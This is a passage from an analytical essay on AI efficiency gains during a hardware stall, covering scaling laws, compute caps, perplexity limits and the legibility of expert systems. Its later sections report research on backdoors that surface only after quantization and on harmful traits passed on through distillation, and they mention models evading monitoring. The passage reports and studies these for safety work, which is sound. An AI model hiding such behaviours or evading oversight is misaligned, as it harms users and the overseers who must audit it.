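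Multiplying such gains together, along with the gain from replacing the kind of network used before transformers, gives a predicted total of 21.7-fold. When Gundlach and colleagues compared the complete old and new systems, the gain was only 7.9-fold. An old part often fits badly into a modern network, so ablations can exaggerate what each improvement contributed. The team then multiplied the 7.9-fold gain by rough estimates from other research of twofold for mixtures of experts, threefold for better data and 1.6-fold for better ways of dividing text into tokens. The result is about 76-fold, almost 300 times less than 22,000.

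The missing factor seems to come from *scale-dependent improvements*, whose gain changes with the size of the training run. To look for them, the team trained three kinds of network at a range of sizes. The oldest was the LSTM, which reads text one token at a time and carries forward a fixed-size summary of what it has read. The others were a transformer with four of its parts changed back to older versions and a modern one. The LSTMs had 1.6 to 20.5 million weights and the transformers 1.6 to 29 million. For each kind, the team fitted the curve

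*L* − 1.9 = *A* × *C*^(−*α*),

where *L* is the prediction error, *C* is the training computation, and 1.9 is the error that no model can avoid because text is partly unpredictable. The last column follows from the exponents.

| Network | Exponent *α* | Increase in computation that halves the avoidable error |
| --- | --- | --- |
| LSTM | 0.067 | about 31,000-fold |
| Older transformer | 0.089 | about 2,400-fold |
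| Modern transformer | 0.093 | about 1,700-fold |

The modern transformer's advantage over the LSTM grew from 7.9-fold at an avoidable error of 3.4 to 29-fold at 2.5. These exponents imply that each tenfold increase in the transformer's budget raises its advantage about 2.4-fold. The two transformers have almost the same exponent, so the modern one's four newer parts help about equally at every size.

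Forethought's *The Scaling Paradox* (2025) argues that a year of algorithmic progress divides the computation required for a given quality by about three, but that computation still rises just as steeply as quality improves. This describes the changes between the two transformers well, but not the change from LSTMs to transformers, which made the rise much less steep.

The second scale-dependent improvement was correcting the sizing mistake. In 2020, OpenAI researchers led by Jared Kaplan recommended spending most of any extra computation on a larger model and relatively little on more text. Two years later, DeepMind's work on its Chinchilla model showed that model size and the amount of text should grow at about the same rate. The mistake hardly mattered in small runs but wasted more computation in larger ones. Gundlach and colleagues calculated this waste from published formulas instead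 of training new models. It isn't clear how many developers had followed OpenAI's recommendation.

Extended to a typical budget for notable models in 2023, about 1.3 × 10²² FLOP, the gains since the LSTM multiply to

352 × 3.7 × 2.6 ≈ 3,360.

The 352 is the switch from LSTMs to transformers, the 3.7 is the corrected sizing, and the 2.6 covers everything else the team included, mostly mixtures of experts. Because gains multiply, the team divides the credit by their logarithms:

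(ln 352 + ln 3.7) / ln 3,360 ≈ 88%.

Two changes account for 88% of the progress the team could explain. The total is 6.5 times smaller than Epoch AI's. Better data, improvements nobody tested or errors in the exponents might explain the difference.

The 2023 figure extrapolates the curves to about 65,000 times the compute of the largest transformer run, which used roughly 2 × 10¹⁷ FLOP, judging by its size and the amount of text. When the team made the difference between the LSTM and transformer exponents 25% smaller or larger, keeping the curves fixed at 10¹⁶ FLOP, the total ranged from 485 to 35,860. The team also says that better-tuned LSTMs might scale better than its own did. The exact share of 88% is therefore unreliable, but the two changes made up most of the total in every variation the team tried.

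Josephson's group at the University of Chicago reached a similar conclusion with a larger network. Three improvements that help at any size gave a combined gain of about 3.5-fold in a version of GPT-2 with 165 million weights. Josephson credits the transformer with a 10- to 50-fold gain at large scale, based on other research. The group relied mostly on the literature to decide which improvements depend on scale, so this is weaker evidence than the LSTM runs.

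Scale dependence also makes yearly rates of efficiency gain misleading. If a lab trained ever larger mixtures of experts without changing its methods, Gundlach and colleagues' estimates imply that its models would seem to become 63% more efficient every year compared with LSTMs, because the transformer's advantage over LSTMs grows with scale. Compared with dense transformers, the same models would show a constant twofold gain and no yearly progress. A fast rate measured against LSTMs is therefore weak evidence of how much efficiency would improve in a stall, when the relevant comparison is with the methods people already use.

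### Progress with the budget held fixed

Forethought used an earlier version of Gundlach and colleagues' study, whose numbers differed somewhat, to estimate how fast methods would have improved if training runs had stayed the same size. With the actual growth in computation, efficiency rose 21,400-fold from 2017 to 2025, doubling about every 7 months. If training runs had stayed at 10¹⁸ FLOP, it would have risen 155-fold, doubling about every 13 months.

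Even the slower rate comes mostly from the transformer. In the earlier version, the transformer's gain was 6-fold at 10¹⁵ FLOP and 28-fold at 10¹⁷, which suggests about 60-fold at 10¹⁸. All other advances would then have contributed a gain of only about 2.6-fold in eight years, or 13% a year. By this measure, a developer who already had transformers in 2017 and never got a bigger compute budget would have seen very slow progress.

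The measure covers only how well a model predicts text after its main training, so it misses most of what reinforcement learning, longer reasoning and better tools have added since. Forethought thinks reinforcement learning probably depends on scale too, because a model has to succeed sometimes before training can reinforce its successes, but says there is no conclusive evidence.

The gain from mixtures of experts may also depend more on scale than the fixed twofold figure suggests. Forethought cites *Towards Greater Leverage*, which estimates a sevenfold gain at 10²² FLOP, and *Scaling Laws for Fine-Grained Mixture-of-Experts*, which estimates a twentyfold gain at 10²⁰. The estimates differ, but both papers found that the gain grows with computation. If so, even less of past progress would have been available with a fixed amount of computation.

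Progress is also slower when the budget for running models is fixed. *The Price of Progress* found that scores on GPQA Diamond, a PhD-level science test, rose about half as fast when the price of running the test was held constant. The slowdown was much smaller for coding and competition mathematics.

Companies could still buy more chips in a stall, but spending can't make up for the lack of better hardware indefinitely. Anthropic's computing bill is near $40 billion a year and growing about fourfold annually. At that pace, it would reach $41 trillion in five years, more than the US economy produces in a year. In a stall of ten or twenty years, budgets would have to grow far more slowly than they do now.

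Limited computation also makes good methods harder to find. Multi-query attention, which saves memory, looked unimpressive in 2019 because researchers tested it on models too small to run short of memory. Gundlach and colleagues conclude that limits on computation could slow both the use and the discovery of better methods. Josephson reports Tom Davidson's objection that researchers can extrapolate from smaller experiments. In a stall, researchers would also keep their existing clusters and could run many more experiments at today's largest sizes than they have had time for so far.

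For a similar reason, Forethought thinks progress on a fixed budget could be faster than in the past. If each increase in scale makes new methods worthwhile, researchers in a stall at today's budgets might still have many improvements available that were useless at 10¹⁸ FLOP. Nobody knows how many there are, and the past rate of progress at a small scale is a poor guide.

Efficiency gains also depend on how many people are looking for them. Tadepalli estimates that research staff at leading labs have grown about 2.4-fold a year, and that each doubling of all the research done so far has made AI about 2.1 times as efficient. With that much hiring, the next doubling of research takes less than ten months. If hiring stopped and research output were proportional to the number of staff, the next three doublings would take 14, 28 and 56 months. A tenfold gain in efficiency would then take almost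 nine years, compared with two and a half at the current pace.

AI systems could replace the missing staff. More efficient models would let the same chips run more automated researchers, who could then improve efficiency further. In Tadepalli's model, this loop sustains itself only if each doubling of research more than doubles efficiency and AI takes over the remaining human tasks quickly enough. The central estimate is that a doubling of research multiplies efficiency by 2.1, barely above the first threshold, with a range of 1.4 to 5.7. Both conditions held in 49% of simulations, a figure Tadepalli says isn't a probability. The model leaves out the computation needed for training and experiments, where scale-dependent methods would pose the biggest problem.

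### If general gains fade

Built-in knowledge would become somewhat more competitive if general methods slowed down this much. A hand-built system that starts ten times as efficient as a general learner would keep its lead for about 19 years if the learner's algorithms improved 13% a year, compared with nine years at 30% a year and two years at threefold a year. These figures assume that the general learner has a fixed budget and no better hardware. If general methods had only a sixfold gain left, the hand-built system would always keep some of its advantage. Expert systems for much smaller domains would also become competitive, because they would have smaller efficiency gains from general methods to beat.

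Slow efficiency gains don't help every kind of built-in knowledge. The limits on quantization and kernel improvements apply to a network with built-in molecular symmetry as much as to any other network. Systems that hardly use neural networks, such as rules for routine tax questions, would benefit most.

The case for efficiency engineering looks strong for the first several years of a stall. Labs could still raise hardware utilization, use lower-precision numbers and distill the large models they already have. Later gains would depend on better data and new designs, which arrive irregularly. Gundlach and colleagues credit one design change between 2012 and 2023 with a 352-fold gain at large scale. Another change a tenth that size would wipe out a tenfold lead at once, so anyone planning to maintain an expert system for 19 years would have to assume that no such change will come.

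Gains from better data also support Brooks's doubts about separating the two kinds of engineering. Some of these gains come from training examples that AI companies pay experts to write, and Byrnes says companies spend billions of dollars a year on this. A tax lawyer's worked answers mostly help a model with tax, so they count as domain knowledge by the same test as labelled road signs, even though they are used to train a general learner. If kernels and number formats reached their limits, labs would have more reason to buy such examples, so experts could become more valuable in a stall without anyone going back to hand-built systems.

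## What the answer changes in forecasts and in limits on computing power

Anyone forecasting AI progress through a hardware stall has to estimate how fast general methods would improve during it. AI progress would slow moderately if the methods kept improving at their old pace, but it could nearly stop if those improvements depend on researchers having ever more computation for experiments. Governments that want to restrain AI by limiting computation need the same estimate, because better methods let developers achieve more under a limit.

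### A model of slower computing growth

METR, a research organisation that tests AI systems, tracks the length of the software tasks that AI agents can complete. An agent has a *time horizon* of one hour at 50% reliability if it succeeds half the time on tasks that take a skilled person an hour. From 2019 to 2025, the longest time horizon doubled about every seven months. In *Forecasting AI Time Horizon Under Compute Slowdowns*, Whitfill, Snodin and Becker (2025) estimated how slower growth in computing power would affect this trend.

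Their model starts from two equations:

*Y* = *F*(*AC*)

d*A*/d*t* ∝ *A*^(1 − *β*) × *E*^*λ*

The time horizon *Y* depends on effective compute, which is training computation *C* times algorithmic efficiency *A*. Efficiency improves faster when researchers have more computation *E* for experiments. The exponent *λ* sets how much the extra experiments help, and *β* sets how quickly new ideas get harder to find.

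Dividing the second equation by *A* gives the growth rate of efficiency, which is proportional to *E*^*λ*/*A*^*β*. This rate can stay constant only if *A*^*β* grows as fast as *E*^*λ*. In the long run, efficiency therefore grows *λ*/*β* times as fast as experimental computation, measured by the yearly change in the logarithm of each. One estimate for OpenAI puts *λ*/*β* at about 0.95, so efficiency would grow almost as fast as experimental computation.

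Both computation and the time horizon grew at steady rates from 2019 to 2025. Given the rest of the model, that implies that *F* is a power law, in which each doubling of effective compute multiplies the time horizon by the same factor. If training and experiments also keep constant shares of total computation, then

growth of *Y* = *γ* × (1 + *λ*/*β*) × growth of computation,

where *γ* is the exponent of the power law. Halving the growth of computation would halve the growth of the time horizon.

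Whitfill and colleagues tested the power law on Meta's Llama 3.1 and Alibaba's Qwen 2.5. Each family contains models of several sizes trained with the same methods, so *A* is constant within it. If the power law holds, the logarithm of the time horizon should rise in a straight line with the logarithm of training computation, with the same slope in both families. A single slope explained 91% of the variation left after allowing for each family's level on each benchmark. The lines flattened for the largest models, perhaps because Meta trained every size of Llama on the same amount of text. Correcting for this raised the figure to 95%.

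The slope gives a *γ* of about 0.45, so ten times as much computation makes the time horizon 2.8 times as long. Two families are weak evidence, and the team doesn't treat the test as decisive.

The team based its forecast on OpenAI's projections of its spending on computation, in which growth slows from about 2028. Agents would then complete month-long tasks at 50% reliability in 2033, instead of 2029 on the old trend. At 80% reliability, the delay would be seven years. Delays are longer for longer tasks and stricter reliability because agents reach the easier milestones before the slowdown begins. If the flattening for large models is real, week-long tasks would also be delayed by seven years instead of two.

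The slowdown in this forecast comes entirely from spending. The team assumed that computation per dollar would keep improving at its 2018–2025 rate, so a hardware stall would delay these dates further.

### One stall, three forecasts

The same formula can turn each view of a hardware stall into a date. Suppose that before the stall, computation grows fourfold a year and general methods become three times as efficient. With *γ* at 0.454, the time horizon doubles about every seven months, as METR measured. Then hardware price-performance stops improving, and AI companies raise their spending on computation by 20% a year, so computation also grows 20% a year. When the stall begins, the best agents can complete tasks that take a person one working day. The time they need to reach a working month of 21 days is

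*t* = ln 21 / (0.454 × *g*),

where *g* is the growth of effective compute, again measured in logarithms.

| Case | Yearly growth in effective compute | Doubling time of task length | Time from one day to one month |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| No stall | 12-fold | 7 months | 2.7 years |
| General efficiency keeps tripling every year | 3.6-fold | 14 months | 5.2 years |
| General efficiency gains fade with computing growth | 1.43-fold | 4.3 years | 19 years |
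| Effort moves to domain systems, in a subject without one | 1.31-fold | 5.7 years | 25 years |
| Effort moves to domain systems, in a subject with one | 1.31-fold, after a tenfold lead | 5.7 years | 16 years |

If general methods kept improving at their old pace, the stall would delay AI that can do month-long tasks by two and a half years. If their gains slowed to 0.95 times the growth of computation, or 19% a year, the delay would be about 16 years. A forecaster would therefore learn more from studying how efficiency gains depend on computation than from predicting the exact year chips stop improving.

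Nineteen years is probably too long, because efficiency gains would fall to their new rate gradually. On the first day of the stall, researchers would learn as much from an experiment as they did the day before, and progress would slow only as ideas got harder to find. Whitfill and colleagues ignore this transition, which is reasonable while computation is growing quickly, but in a stall the transition would take years. If *β* is 1, efficiency would still rise almost tenfold in the first five years, and agents would reach month-long tasks after about 14 years.

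In the last two rows, half of the general efficiency gains disappear because engineers build domain systems instead, each of which gives a one-time gain equivalent to ten times more computation. AI can then do month-long tasks almost nine years earlier in subjects with such a system than in those without one. A single forecast date would therefore be misleading, especially one based on METR's measure, which covers only software, where someone would almost certainly have built a domain system.

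The calculation also assumes that built-in knowledge has the same effect as extra computation on the length of tasks AI can complete. That is doubtful for Deep Blue's rule about rooks, which reduces the computation needed to judge a chess position but doesn't help with completing a month-long project.

### Faster research on the same chips

Whitfill and colleagues treat computing power for experiments as the only bottleneck in research. In their model, adding researchers, human or artificial, makes no difference, so AI can't keep speeding up its own improvement on fixed hardware. In an appendix they add human researchers, using OpenAI's staff growth of 1.6-fold a year. Halving the growth of computing power then slows the time horizon's growth by about 45% instead of 50%. But the number of AI researchers could grow much faster than human staff, and they might also get better at the work.

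The *AI Futures Timelines and Takeoff Model* (2025) distinguishes coding, which lets researchers set up experiments faster, from "research taste", the ability to choose good experiments and learn from them. The computation available for experiments soon limits the gains from automated coding. Better taste lets researchers learn more from each experiment, so it could speed up progress even if the supply of computation never grew.

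Whitfill and colleagues' equations can be extended to show when acceleration would continue. Suppose better taste makes each unit of experimental computation *A*^*τ* times as useful. With *E* fixed, the growth rate of efficiency is then proportional to *A*^(*λτ* − *β*). It rises over time if *τ* is greater than *β*/*λ*, or about 1.05, which means each doubling of efficiency would have to make experiments slightly more than twice as useful.

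It is hard to say whether AI systems would meet this condition. The model's developers say they based only some of its parameter values on data and guessed the rest by intuition. In some of their simulations, AI goes from automating AI research to superintelligence within months, while in others progress stalls until more computing power becomes available.

Eli Lifland, one of the model's developers, gave a 60% chance that superintelligence would follow within three years of fully automated coding, compared with 43% in the model's output. He raised the figure partly because AI might also automate chip design and production, which wouldn't help if hardware had stalled. He also reasoned that companies with abundant AI labour could choose research that needs less computation, which would still apply in a stall.

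The timing of the stall could matter too. Forethought points out that if larger runs make new kinds of improvement possible, a stall that began when training runs used 10³² FLOP could leave AI researchers more room for acceleration than one that began at 10²⁷.

### Measurements from 2026

Measurements from 2026 show faster progress than the steady trend behind the forecast, though they can't test the predicted slowdown, which starts around 2028. Epoch AI's *AI capabilities progress has sped up* dates a 90% acceleration in its index of AI capabilities to April 2024 and a 40% acceleration in METR's time horizon to October 2024. METR's revised measurements, published in early 2026, show the time horizon doubling about every four months in models from 2024 and 2025. After two years at that pace, the time horizon would be about six times as long as at the old pace, so forecasts that start from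 the old trend would move earlier.

The speed-up roughly coincided with the spread of reasoning models and a greater focus on reinforcement learning. It may be partly temporary, because reinforcement learning used little computation at first. Companies could expand it much faster than their total computing, but only until it made up a large share of that total.

Larger training runs don't seem to explain the recent gains. 机器之心's *Anthropic罕见公开损失曲线，曝光3代超强内部模型* (2026) reports that Sam McCandlish, Anthropic's chief architect, said most Claude models released in 2026 took less than 10²⁶ FLOP each to train, and many took far less. They included models that advanced the frontier. Mohri and colleagues put the largest training runs at 5 × 10²⁶ FLOP.

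This is encouraging for anyone who hopes better methods could replace better chips. But Anthropic may have spent some of its growing computing budget on more experiments. If so, its efficiency gains would fit Whitfill and colleagues' model and would fade in a hardware stall.

### How better methods erode a training cap

A government could create something like a stall by capping the computation in any single training run. Developers at the cap could still buy better chips, run more experiments below it and spend more on running their models. If experimental computation kept growing fourfold a year, Whitfill and colleagues' formula implies that a fixed cap would lengthen the time horizon's doubling time from about 7 months to about 14. A hardware stall would slow progress more, because it would also affect experiments.

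*An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence*, a treaty proposal that Forethought discusses, would cap training runs at 10²⁴ FLOP. It also notes that the computation needed for a given level of ability falls by a factor of three each year. McCandlish's 10²⁶ FLOP is a hundred times the proposed cap, so developers could match such a model under the cap once their methods became a hundred times as efficient.

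| Improvement in efficiency under the cap | Time until 10²⁴ FLOP achieves what 10²⁶ does now |
| --- | --- |
| Threefold a year | 4.2 years |
| Doubling every 13 months | 7.2 years |
| 30% a year | 18 years |
| 13% a year | 38 years |

Regulators could respond by lowering the cap. To offset a threefold yearly gain, they would have to cut it to about 4 × 10²¹ FLOP after five years, less than a third of the compute typically used to train notable models in 2023. More and more organisations could train models that large, and inspectors would have to watch all of them.

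The treaty proposal also calls for banning research into better algorithms, which its drafters admit is "controversial and normally a bad idea" but consider necessary because they expect the cap to erode so quickly. Forethought replies that if most past gains depended on growing training runs, the threefold rate wouldn't continue under a cap. An improvement that depends on scale could provide only the gain it offers at 10²⁴ FLOP, so the cap would remain effective for longer and the case for banning research would be weaker.

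That reply is strongest for a model's main training on text. Even there, the slower rates in the table come from runs of about 10¹⁸ FLOP or smaller and may not apply to runs a million times larger. Developers could also distill large models trained before the cap, or let a capped model reason for longer, without a training run above the cap. Hand-built systems would stay under it too, since writing rules uses almost no training computation. This matters little for most subjects, but a narrow system for finding security flaws could be dangerous even if it could do nothing else.

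By contrast, *AI 2040*, another proposal that Forethought describes, would let training runs grow from 10²⁶ FLOP to 10³² FLOP in 2035 while governments slowed algorithmic progress. Forethought doubts that this would work, because scale-dependent improvements get easier to spot as runs grow. If nobody had invented the transformer, even a badly built one would now beat the older LSTM networks by a margin researchers could hardly miss. Scale dependence therefore undermines a policy that limits only research, though it helps one that limits computation.

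### Limiting ability instead

A limit on what models can do wouldn't weaken as methods improved. In November 2026, OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, and president, Greg Brockman, proposed such limits in *People must remain in control of the future*. AI labs would agree on how far AI may exceed human ability and would have to show adequate safeguards before passing each threshold. The limits could loosen as safety methods and human abilities improved. The first limit would depend on whether people can still monitor what models do. Constantin (2026) points out in *OpenAI wants limits on how much smarter than people AI can get* that the proposal doesn't specify where that limit should be, who would check compliance or what would happen to a lab that broke the rules.

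OpenAI wants to measure progress by *perplexity*, which it calls its "closest approximation of model IQ". Its chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, had suggested the measure a week earlier. Pachocki (2026), in *Perplexity and Intelligence*, argues that most of what modern AI can do comes from learning to predict an enormous amount of data. Perplexity is low when a model gives high probabilities to the tokens that actually come next in text it hasn't seen:

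log-perplexity = average of −log *q*(actual next token).

This is the prediction error, or *loss*, that developers track during *pretraining*, a model's main training on text. According to KIberblick's *OpenAI will KI-Tempo an der Perplexity messen* (2026), OpenAI tests its models on its internal source code. According to overfeed.news' *OpenAI publishes Perplexity and Intelligence post* (2026), GPT-3.5 scored about 0.99 and GPT-4 about 0.91, and a model at about 0.76 began producing groundbreaking mathematics. OpenAI expects further transformative abilities between 0.68 and 0.70. If these are natural logarithms, GPT-3.5's average uncertainty was equivalent to choosing among 2.7 equally likely tokens, and that of the model at 0.76 was equivalent to choosing among 2.1.

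A lab would reach a perplexity limit whether it lowered its loss with more chips or with better methods, so efficiency gains couldn't weaken the limit as they weaken a cap on computation. For this reason, the commentator Tenobrus prefers a perplexity limit to a limit on computation alone, as quoted in Mowshowitz's *OpenAI Shares Perplexity As Measure of Intelligence* (2026).

Jared Kaplan, Anthropic's chief science officer, replied in December in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier* (2026). He praised the idea and published Anthropic's own loss figures, but listed three drawbacks. The first is that pretraining loss leaves out the reinforcement learning that follows. 凤凰网's *Anthropic回应AI限速设想* (2026) gives his examples. OpenAI's GPT-4o and o1 have almost the same loss but score 127 and 142.5 on a combined measure of ability. GPT-4.5 has a lower loss than o3 but scores 137,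 against o3's 149. A perplexity limit would therefore have stopped GPT-4.5 before the more capable o3.

The second drawback is that a lab could change its training to make the loss look worse without making the model less capable. *Analysis of limiting pre-training perplexity as a pacing proposal* (Larsen, Lifland and Westover, 2026) gives an extreme example. A model that can never write the letter Z assigns zero probability to any text containing one, so its perplexity on that text is infinite, but it could still be extremely capable. Auditors would notice that trick, but they might miss subtler ones.

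Kaplan's third objection is that the limit would push labs towards more reinforcement learning, which Kaplan thinks carries a greater risk of models acting against people's intentions. Anthropic has thousands of environments for this training and evidence that flawed ones contributed to some recent incidents. Kaplan would also track the overall ability of finished models, their ability to evade monitoring and how much AI speeds up AI research.

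Lorica (2026), summarizing Kaplan's reply in *The Case Against a Single AI Speed Limit*, notes that labs could also keep looking for better training methods while they waited at the limit. Larsen and colleagues worry that a rival could steal these unused methods, or that AI ability could jump when the limit was relaxed. The size of the jump depends on how fast methods improve in the meantime. If they improved threefold each year for two years, a lab that returned to its old training budget would have nine times as much effective compute. By Whitfill and colleagues' power law, its models' time horizon would become 2.7 times as long. If methods improved by 30% a year instead, the time horizon would grow by only about 27% over the two years. But the jump could be larger if some of the new methods were scale-dependent and the lab also moved to bigger training runs.

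Larsen and colleagues still support the limit, because a delay is useful unless faster progress afterwards does more harm than the delay prevented. They would support it more strongly if it also restricted research on training methods. They also think today's pretrained models may already be good enough for later training to turn them into superhuman AI researchers, in which case a perplexity limit alone wouldn't work for long.

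A perplexity limit could also encourage work on particular subjects more directly than a hardware stall would. More efficient pretraining would still save labs money, but it could no longer make their models more capable. To sell a better model, they would have to improve it in other ways, such as by building reinforcement learning environments for law or medicine, buying worked answers from experts or giving the model specialised software. Perplexity on source code would change little as a result, but Kaplan's proposed tests of finished models could detect the improvements if they covered the subjects the labs had worked on.

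## Whether the winning systems would be readable by people

A hardware stall might seem likely to bring back AI systems that follow written rules, because it would make expert knowledge more valuable. People could monitor such systems more easily. This hope depends on expert-built systems being *legible*, to the extent that people can tell from a system why it does what it does, and on general learners becoming less legible as engineers make them cheaper.

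### What MYCIN's rules left out

In the 1970s, researchers at Stanford built MYCIN, a program that advised doctors on treating infections, and they wanted users to be able to follow its reasoning. When MYCIN asked a question, the doctor could type WHY to see the rule behind it. Typing WHY again showed what that rule was for, and the doctor could keep going up to the main goal of identifying the organism. Under one rule, if a patient has bacterial meningitis, the evidence is only circumstantial and the patient is taking corticosteroids, the cause may be E. coli (0.4), Klebsiella pneumoniae (0.2) or Pseudomonas aeruginosa (0.1).

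Clancey's *Extensions to Rules for Explanation and Tutoring* describes an attempt to teach medical students from MYCIN's rules. The rules turned out to leave out the reasons behind them. For example, one rule was not to give tetracycline to children under eight. The drug collects in growing bones and permanently blackens the teeth, but MYCIN contained no record of this. Someone who knows only the rule can't judge when an infection is dangerous enough to justify breaking it.

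The numbers were also hard to interpret. The 0.4 for E. coli generally combined how likely the organism was with how important it was to consider when choosing a treatment, and a reader couldn't separate the two. Some conditions had no medical meaning. A rule about alcoholics over 17 mentioned age only so that the program wouldn't ask whether a child was an alcoholic. When several rules could settle the same question, MYCIN tried them in the order people had entered them, so the rule's number was often the only reason it asked a particular question first.

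Doctors who followed the rules often couldn't explain them either. Clancey therefore wrote a program that restated the 40 meningitis rules as steps in an infection, in which an organism enters the body, travels, multiplies and causes symptoms. Alcoholism, for instance, makes it easier for organisms from the mouth to reach the lungs and weakens the body's defences. This made the rules much easier to understand, but it took more knowledge engineering, and reasoning through every step would have made diagnosis less efficient. So builders who care only about performance have little reason to write the explanations down.

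Clancey reported in *The Epistemology of a Rule-Based Expert System* (1981) that people who hadn't written MYCIN's rules found them difficult to change. His *Notes on "Epistemology of a Rule-based Expert System"* (1993) treats even the added explanations as accounts of why someone wrote a rule. Such accounts can help people improve the rule but don't prove it correct.

MYCIN was still far more readable than a neural network in one respect, because anyone could see exactly which rules had produced a piece of advice and delete one that was wrong. That is valuable after an accident, even if nobody remembers why the rule was there.

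### Thousands of rules that keep changing

A collection of rules can be hard to understand even when each rule is easy to read. The computer company DEC used XCON, a rule-based system, to work out which parts a customer's computer needed. According to *Assessing the Maintainability of XCON-in-RIME* (Soloway, Bachant and Jensen, 1987), it grew to 6,200 rules in seven years, and about half of them changed every year, or about 12 every working day. XCON performed well, but it became so hard to change that DEC developed a new rule language for its successor.

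Someone who read all of XCON would have found half of that knowledge out of date a year later. The reader would also have had to consider how the rules affected each other, and 6,200 rules form about 19 million pairs. Yen, Juang and MacGregor, in *Using Polymorphism to Improve Expert Systems Maintainability*, blame part of the problem on rules whose role in the system is unclear. Clancey also found such rules in MYCIN.

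### Chess terms that people could switch off

Stockfish's old chess evaluation is a better example of what people could lose. It had 13 named terms, including material, mobility, king safety and passed pawns. For most of these terms, the program calculated White's score, subtracted Black's and added the result to the total, as a code excerpt from the University of Vermont shows. If a position scored badly, a player could see whether the cause was a weak king or badly placed pieces.

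The developers deleted this code in 2023, which led to an argument in *Stockfish removes classical evaluation* (2023), a forum thread started by Marek Soszynski. The developer of ShashChess, a modified version of Stockfish, objected that the neural network was a black box. With the old evaluation, a program could give a weaker player a realistic opponent by switching off the terms that such a player tends to ignore. Players could also compare the two evaluations to see where the network's differed from what they had learned in books. Elsewhere in the thread, the same developer wrote that many grandmasters found this useful.

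The removal affected fewer people than the complaint suggests. Another poster in *Stockfish removes classical evaluation* pointed out that standard Stockfish had never let users change the terms. Only modified versions did, and ShashChess kept the old evaluation for its handicap mode. Anyone can still download an older Stockfish. Players lost the convenience of having the old evaluation in the newest version. According to the same poster, nobody was developing that evaluation further.

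The ShashChess developer rated the old evaluation about 200 Elo points below the network. By the standard Elo formula, it would score 24% against the network, though it would still beat any human. Stockfish's developers wanted the strongest program with the least code to maintain, so legibility mattered little to them. Companies competing to sell AI during a hardware stall would probably have similar priorities unless customers or regulators demanded legible systems.

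Even the old evaluation explained only the score of a single position. Stockfish compared an enormous number of positions before choosing a move, so a list of 13 terms could not fully explain its choice.

Researchers have also used the old terms to describe neural networks. *The Algorithm Is Not the Behavior* (2025) used the terms from Stockfish 8 to track which chess concepts each layer of a network prioritizes. It took the list from an earlier study that had found human-like concepts inside AlphaZero. *Bridging the Human-AI Knowledge Gap* (2023) notes that the earlier study mostly looked for concepts people already had. Expert knowledge can therefore help people understand a general learner even when it isn't built into the system.

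### Programs that nobody has to read

If narrow systems do return, language models will probably write many of them, and people might not read the code. Corrêa and colleagues, for example, chose their planning heuristics by testing them, which works just as well if nobody reads the code.

Suppose a company has a model write 1,000 domain programs of 500 lines each, at $10 per program. If an expert can check 200 lines an hour and costs $100 an hour, reading each program costs $250, or 25 times as much as writing it. Reading all of them takes 2,500 hours, more than a year's work for one person. If half of them change every year, as XCON's rules did, rereading those takes another 1,250 hours a year. The company would presumably pay for expert review where a mistake could hurt someone, and rely on automatic tests for the rest.

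When people do read such programs, they learn useful things. In *Beyond the Syntax*, for example, security experts spotted invented details that would have been much harder to find in a network's weights. Clancey found that MYCIN's rules lacked recorded reasons. A model could write down a reason for each rule, but a plausible reason may not be why the rule works. The main advantage of model-written programs is that people can inspect them later if something goes wrong.

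### The version people tested and the version they use

Some efficiency techniques hardly affect how readable a model is. A faster kernel gives the same answers apart from rounding. FlashAttention, one such kernel, makes one common kind of inspection less convenient because it never stores the full table of attention weights between tokens. Researchers who want the table have to compute it with a slower program.

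Quantization changes the weights, and average scores can hide the effect. *Accuracy Is Not All You Need* (Dutta, Krishnan and colleagues, 2024) compared compressed language models with the originals answer by answer. Even where accuracy was similar, many answers had switched from right to wrong and many others from wrong to right. If a model loses 300 correct answers on a test of 12,000 questions and gains 295 others, its score falls by only 0.04 percentage points, but about one answer in 20 has changed. A hospital that had checked the original model's answers about drug doses couldn't assume that the compressed one would give the same answers.

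Rounding also leaves room for tampering. In a block with a scale factor of 0.02, any weight between 0.035 and 0.05 becomes 0.04 in 4-bit storage, so an attacker can change the original weight within this range without affecting the 4-bit model. In *Exploiting LLM Quantization*, Egashira, Vero and colleagues (2024) trained a model to behave harmfully, for example by writing insecure code. They then retrained the full-precision weights to behave normally, keeping each one within the range that rounds to the same stored value. The full-precision model appeared harmless, but the harmful behaviour came back when a user quantized it.

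Pruning, which permanently removes weights, can also damage a model's performance unevenly. Hooker, Courville and colleagues (2019) found in *What Do Compressed Deep Neural Networks Forget?* that pruning image classifiers barely changed overall accuracy but made performance on a small set of images much worse. Many of those images were unusual or hard for people to label.

The compressed model itself is no harder to read. A quantized network has the same neurons and connections as the original, and researchers can study it with the same tools. But they have to study the version that customers use, and in a stall there might be many such versions of each model, because companies would want to get more out of every chip.

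### Traits that distillation passes on

Distillation creates a less obvious problem, because training data that looks harmless can change a model's behaviour. In *Subliminal Learning*, Cloud, Le and colleagues (2025) told a teacher model that it loved owls and had it write lists of numbers. They removed anything that wasn't a plain list of numbers and trained a student model on the rest. The student named the owl as its favourite animal 12% of the time before training and more than 60% of the time afterwards, although the data never mentioned owls.

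Harmful traits can spread in the same way. Cloud and colleagues trained a student model on a misbehaving teacher model's worked maths solutions, after filtering out wrong answers and anything that looked harmful. Nearly 10% of the student's answers to unrelated open-ended questions were harmful, compared with under 1% for students of normal teachers.

The effect mostly disappeared when teacher and student came from different base models. Cloud and colleagues explain this with a theorem about a teacher and student that start from the same weights. If the teacher then changes slightly, a small training step that makes the student imitate its outputs, on any subject, cannot move the student's weights away from the teacher's and will generally move them closer. This suggests that distillation is riskier when the two models share a base model. DeepSeek's specialists and the student they teach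 presumably do, so hidden traits could pass between them. An Amazon model that learns from Claude probably starts from different weights, which should block this route, though it could still pick up anything visible in Claude's answers.

Examining the student itself might reveal such a trait, even though reading its training data won't. Shone and Dunlap (2026) compared each neuron in a fine-tuned model with the same neuron in the original, in work for a fellowship programme at Anthropic (*Returning to the Neuron Basis for Interpretability, Part 2*). This helped an automated auditor find hidden behaviours. Their test cases included subliminal learning and backdoors (behaviours that appear only after a trigger).

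### Sparsity for speed and sparsity for reading

A mixture of experts skips whole sub-networks, but the connections inside each expert remain dense. To make a network readable, researchers use a different kind of sparsity, in which each neuron connects to only a few others, so a person can trace the path from input to output.

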